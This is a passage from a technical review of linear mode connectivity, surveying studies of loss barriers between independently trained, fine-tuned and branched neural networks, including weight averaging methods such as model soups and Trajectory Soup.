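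In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that the gate has no other symmetries, apart from degenerate cases such as two identical experts. The proof for sparse gates, which use only the highest-scoring experts for each input, needs stronger assumptions because an expert can behave arbitrarily on inputs for which the gate never selects it. They report LMC between independently trained models with dense, sparse and shared-expert designs, after using an algorithm to match the experts. Permutations were enough to align the models in their experiments, whereas Theus and colleagues needed a rotation to align ordinary transformers.

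### AdamW and Muon

Zhang and colleagues, who built the two-layer example in which AdamW and Muon reach separate solutions, also trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights on five text collections. They used five random seeds and tuned the settings separately for each optimizer. They then aligned pairs of models with the learned matching of Theus and colleagues and measured the barrier in validation loss. The table compares the barrier along a straight line with the barrier along a path with one bend.

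| Text collection | AdamW, straight | Muon, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

None of the ten straight lines had a barrier close to zero. On BookCorpus, a barrier of 0.34 corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 28 to 39. The optimizer made little difference, as Muon's barriers were lower on every collection but by at most 0.08. On three of the five collections, this gap was within the variation between seeds.

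The low barriers on the bent paths are weaker evidence. The bend point is a full set of weights that starts as the average of the two models and is then trained on the data for up to ten epochs. It makes up at least 80% of every mixture used in this training, so it is close to being a third trained model. Even so, the loss stayed low between the bend and the ends, which this training did not guarantee.

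AdamW produces weight matrices with a few unusually large singular values, while Muon's singular values are more even. Zhang and colleagues measured this difference with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Along a bent path from an eight-layer AdamW model to an eight-layer Muon model, the stable rank of one matrix rose steadily from 61 to 140, and the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The stable rank hardly changed on paths between two models trained with the same optimizer.

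The barrier table covers only pairs trained with the same optimizer, so it doesn't show whether a straight line between an AdamW model and a Muon model has a higher barrier after alignment. On nearly all the collections of unfamiliar text, models partway along the mixed path had lower loss than the average of the two endpoints.

The theory in this study covers two-layer networks. Earlier work suggests that AdamW limits the size of the largest weight and Muon the size of the largest singular value. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough network, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form one connected set. Whether the two sets touch depends on the data and the strength of weight decay. The path connecting two solutions can have any shape, so the theorem does not predict that the loss stays flat along a straight line between them.

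### Larger language models

No experiment described here has shown a near-zero barrier on the straight line between two ordinary language models trained from different initialisations. Theus and colleagues tested only one pair of small GPT-2s, citing limited computing resources. Zhang and colleagues' models have 30 million weights, but only about 5 million are in the attention and feed-forward layers, and the rest are in tables that convert between words and vectors. Verma and Elbayad tested larger BERT models but used only permutations.

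For larger models, the evidence concerns whether individual coordinates match, not loss barriers. Sweeney compared separately pretrained models, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Signed permutations of the whole residual stream predicted one model's activations from the other's worse than a constant would. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates kept the same partner in the other model across different sets of prompts. Signed permutations alone are therefore unlikely to align such models, but a rotation might, since it doesn't need coordinates to correspond one to one.

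Very wide ResNets are linearly connected after matching, and often without it, but neither Theus and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the width of their language models to see whether the remaining barrier shrinks. Theus and colleagues also aligned only two models at a time, so it is unknown whether one rotation per model could align a whole collection of transformers.

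## Models fine-tuned or branched from one checkpoint

Copies of a network usually become linearly connected if they share the early part of training. Fine-tuned copies share an entire training run, because each starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and continues training on a new task. Weight averaging is used in practice mostly on fine-tuned models because there is often no barrier between them.

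### Fine-tuned image classifiers

In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet classifier on chest X-rays and on separate sets of photographs, clip art and quick sketches. For comparison, they trained networks on each task from random weights.

Test performance stayed flat on the line between two fine-tuned copies, and some networks on the line performed slightly better than either copy. Two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same weights. The table gives the distances between the networks in weight space.

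| Task | Two fine-tuned copies | Fine-tuned copy and pretrained model | Two networks from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Sketches | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |

The fine-tuned copies also moved partly in the same direction. Two copies that each moved 157 units at right angles to each other would end up 222 apart, but the clip-art copies were only 178 apart.

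On three of the tasks, the networks trained from random weights were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned copies. On the X-rays they were only 28% farther apart, but there was still a barrier between them. Distance alone therefore doesn't seem to explain which pairs connect.

The fine-tuned copies made similar mistakes and had similar activations. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the similarity of activations on the X-ray task with a score that is 1 for a perfect match. In the first block of a ResNet-50, the score was 0.82 for two fine-tuned copies and 0.009 for two networks trained from random weights. In the last block, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so the copies had kept the pretrained features mainly in the early layers.

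They also fine-tuned from earlier points in pretraining and found that pretraining could stop somewhat early without reducing accuracy on the new task. They concluded that the network enters its final basin partway through pretraining and stays there during fine-tuning. The evidence for the timing is indirect because it comes from accuracy after fine-tuning, not from barriers.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

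Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models don't always share a basin. They studied copies of BERT on three tasks:

- **MNLI** asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- **QQP** asks whether two questions mean the same thing.
- **CoLA** asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

Each task has a second test set that detects models that rely on shortcuts. For MNLI, one such set contains pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words are the same but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that only checks for shared words gets all of these pairs wrong.

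Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap between every pair of models on ordinary validation data and used these gaps to sort the models into two clusters. They compared 100 models for MNLI, 100 for QQP and 48 for CoLA. Gaps were generally small within a cluster and large between clusters. The table gives each cluster's average score on the ordinary test data and on the shortcut test. The scores are accuracy for MNLI, F1 (which combines precision and recall) for QQP, and a correlation between predicted and true labels for CoLA.

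| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| MNLI, shared words | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the clearest. The 12 models in the smaller cluster were almost as accurate as the others on ordinary data but much worse on the pairs with shared words. The larger cluster also did poorly on these pairs, getting 70% wrong, while random guessing would get half wrong. The smaller cluster tended to do better on another shortcut test, in which the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the clusters as using different heuristics, with the larger one relying on syntax and the smaller one treating sentences as unordered sets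 of words.

The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. On QQP, the clusters differed little on the shortcut test, and ordinary performance predicted the convexity gaps better than the shortcut test did. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, which did better than the other 47 on the unfamiliar sentences. The CoLA runs apparently started with the same output layer, so data order alone separated this model from the rest.

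More training did not merge the clusters. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. The neuron-matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues did not help either. They left every neuron in place, though they may have missed a better permutation.

Curved paths could still join the two MNLI clusters with nearly constant loss on ordinary data, but the loss on the shared-word pairs rose to a peak along these paths. Networks on such a path therefore do about equally well on the original task but generalize differently.

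The clusters also depend on the pretrained model and the fine-tuning recipe. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had convexity gaps similar in size to those of BERT's copies but formed no clear clusters, and they did better than BERT's copies on the shared-word pairs. With BERT, the gaps shrank when Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, so every copy should begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same point.

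### Does more pretraining keep copies together?

Kwok and colleagues also applied their single-perturbation test to fine-tuning. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. The fully pretrained networks were far more stable than networks trained from random weights. A perturbation of up to 1% of the size of the initial weights produced a barrier of at most 0.01, even when applied at the start of fine-tuning.

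The copies did not stay close together, however. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they were about 39 units apart with a perturbation of 0.001% and about 40 with a perturbation of 1%. On CIFAR-100, they were around 70 units apart. Copies that started from a checkpoint very early in pretraining (0.24% of the way through) had barriers closer to those of ordinary training.

In language models, by contrast, longer pretraining sometimes led to larger barriers between fine-tuned copies. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) and RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. That checkpoint was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, with 91% on QNLI compared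 with 89% and 84% for the earlier two. More pretraining can therefore produce fine-tuned copies that are more accurate but average less well.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that the longest-trained BERT had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They note that it had the lowest accuracy on the two tasks before any fine-tuning, with 44% on QNLI compared with 52% and 54%. This is weak evidence because both tasks are binary and the output layer was presumably still untrained, so all of these scores are close to chance.

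They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints led to higher barriers.

No intermediate checkpoints were available for Vision Transformers, so the comparison used finished models. All had been pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, and one had been trained further on the standard 1,000 classes. Barriers between fine-tuned copies of that model were about ten times as high as those between fine-tuned copies of the same-sized model without the extra training. Barrier height may therefore depend more on how long a model was pretrained, or on what data, than on whether it is a language model. But each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, and the extra training changed the kind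 of pretraining as well as the amount.

### Whether connected models compute the same thing

Juneja and colleagues' clusters suggest that a barrier can mark a difference in how two models solve a task. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, made this idea precise. Suppose that each input has separate attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A model is invariant to an attribute if setting that attribute to random values leaves the loss unchanged:

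L(original data) = average of L(data with the attribute set to a random value)

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. A model that recognizes cows by their shape and one that recognizes them by the grass behind them can both have a low loss on ordinary photographs, but they are mechanistically dissimilar.

Lubana and colleagues added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, placed so that its position indicated the class. They trained one ResNet-18 on images with boxes and another on images without them. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's. Curved paths of low loss between the two networks were easy to find, but the straight path had a loss barrier, which remained after activation matching.

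In "Mechanistic Mode Connectivity", Lubana and colleagues argue that if two models are not linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. But linearly connected models can still rely on different cues, and Kwok and colleagues found that copies with no barrier between them still had somewhat different activations.

Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue, because fine-tuned models are often linearly connected to the pretrained model. The warning is plausible, but the implication they state doesn't establish it, because it covers only models that lack a linear connection. They also developed a fine-tuning method that uses the lack of a linear connection to change which cues a model relies on. On artificial datasets, it reduced reliance on misleading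 cues more than other recent methods did.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

*Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models often gives a better model than picking the one that performs best on validation data, which was the usual practice. Unlike an ensemble, the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

The average of several models lies inside the region that they span, so low loss on the lines between pairs is not quite enough. If the whole region is a bowl with constant curvature, a short calculation shows why averaging helps. Take the loss

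L(x, y) = ½(x² + y²)

and two copies at (2, 1) and (2, −1). Each has a loss of 2.5. Their average is (2, 0), with a loss of 2. Averaging removes the error in y, where the copies differ, but leaves the error in x, which they share. In general, the midpoint's loss is lower than the average loss of the two copies by

⅛ × curvature × (distance between the copies)²

so in a bowl, copies that are further apart gain more from averaging. In a real network, going too far apart means leaving the bowl, and then the average can be worse than any of its members.

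According to Juneja and colleagues, this kind of averaging works well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers. They suggest that text classifiers may fall into different basins, so their average lies on the barrier between them.

### Branching the training of a language model

In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to mid-training, the stage of language-model development between pretraining and final fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, higher-quality collection of text. They found that a single long run eventually stops improving and can get worse, so they divided the computation among several runs that branch from one pretrained checkpoint.

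Their main model has 7.9 billion weights, of which it uses 1.3 billion for each token. The method works as follows:

1. Train several branches on the same data, changing the data order, learning rate, batch size, learning-rate schedule or optimizer.
2. Keep only branches whose training loss is within 1% of that of the standard recipe.
3. Within each branch, average the few checkpoints with the lowest validation loss.
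4. Average the results across branches.

In one experiment, some points on the line between the averaged checkpoints of two branches had lower validation loss than either endpoint. The branches had moved in clearly different directions, but their weights could still be usefully averaged.

The table gives the average benchmark accuracy, in percent, for three branches after mid-training and after further fine-tuning on instructions. In the "same budget" rows, the branches together used as many training tokens as the single run. In the "extra budget" rows, every branch ran to full length.

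| Method | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average within a single run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Final checkpoints of the branches, same budget | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, same budget | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Final checkpoints of the branches, extra budget | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, extra budget | 68.96 | 61.52 |

The gain at equal budget is only 0.17 percentage points after mid-training. Each mid-training score is the best of the configurations tried for that method, which can exaggerate small differences. A smaller model with 2 billion weights gained 0.09 points at equal budget and 0.52 with the extra budget. With full-length branches of the main model, the best score rose from 68.79 for two branches to 69.08 for five, and each additional branch added less than the one before.

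Huang and colleagues use the bowl picture to explain why branches help. Under their assumptions, the expected excess loss of the final model, averaged over N branches with K checkpoints each, is

B + V_within/(N·K_eff) + V_between/N

B is the error that remains no matter how many branches one adds. V_within measures how much checkpoints fluctuate within a branch, V_between measures how much branches differ, and K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints per branch. Averaging more checkpoints from a single run reduces only the V_within term, while adding branches reduces both the V_within and V_between terms.

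The formula suggests that interpolating between two branches should help more when they differ, and the measured gain was indeed smaller the more closely the branches' main directions of movement matched (correlation −0.80). But the bowl is an assumption, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that low loss on particular lines does not establish that the whole region between the branches is well behaved. They also acknowledge that overly aggressive changes to the recipe can make the merged model worse than its members.

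### How much diversity branching costs

Branches that share more training are easier to average, but they differ less, so combining them helps less. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how quickly these differences disappear in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They used spread, which is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their pooled predictions. If two models each have a loss of 1.00 and their pooled predictions have a loss of 0.97, the spread is 0.03. Models that always make the same predictions have a spread of zero.

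They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, and branched each run at one of four points. The branches saw the same remaining text in different orders. The comparison runs started from different random weights and also saw the data in different orders. If a run lasts T bytes per weight and branches after b, the share of the independent runs' spread that is lost is approximately

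0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Under the fitted formula, branches lose about 8% of their spread if they separate after 0.5% of training, and 63% if they separate halfway. The formula cannot hold all the way to the end of training, because at b = T the branches are identical and must lose all their spread, but the formula gives 86%. The latest branch point tested was 62.5% of the way through training.

This result supports Fort and colleagues over Frankle and colleagues on whether later forks make more similar predictions, although it measures text-prediction loss rather than disagreements between image classifiers.

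Fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model reduce diversity further. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Pairs of models trained with LoRA from a late checkpoint had a quarter to half the spread of pairs trained from the same checkpoint with all weights updated.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that branches that separate later have more highly correlated weights. Their results show what an ensemble loses when its members share training, but not whether the branches could be averaged, because the study did not measure loss barriers.

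### Shared weights, shared data and short distances

Fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint start from the same weights, usually train on the same data, and often end up close together in weight space. Any of these factors could keep the loss barrier between them low, and few experiments vary the factors separately.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, interpolated between two versions of a language model, one that answers quickly and one that reasons at length. They inferred LMC from the cosine similarity between the versions' weights, which exceeded 0.99 in every layer. Models derived from the same checkpoint can easily be this similar. If each version moved away from the checkpoint by 10% of the checkpoint's length, in directions at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity would still be about 0.99. Whether the loss rises between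 them depends on how sensitive the network is to those particular changes.

Their performance measurements are better evidence. For one pair of models with 4 billion weights, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 78.4% for the fast version, 85.3% at the midpoint and 88.2% for the reasoning version. The midpoint was above the average of the two models, so there was no barrier in accuracy for this pair.

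A larger distance between two models does not always mean a higher barrier, as Kwok and colleagues found with copies of ResNet-50. But Juneja and colleagues found that clustering models by plain distance separated them about as clearly as clustering them by convexity gap. They raise the possibility, which their data cannot rule out, that basins push models apart and that the distance then determines how the models generalize.

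The effect of shared data is equally hard to isolate. Lubana and colleagues found a barrier between two networks, but the networks differed in both their training images and the cues they learned. Kwok and colleagues trained their copies on identical data, so their results do not show whether copies fine-tuned on different data would stay connected.

A more direct test of shared weights would be to pretrain the same model twice from different random weights, fine-tune both on the same data, then align and compare them. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERTs from two pretraining seeds but compared each perturbed copy only with its unperturbed counterpart.

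Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint also start with the same neuron order, so a flat loss along the straight line between their weights doesn't test the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues.
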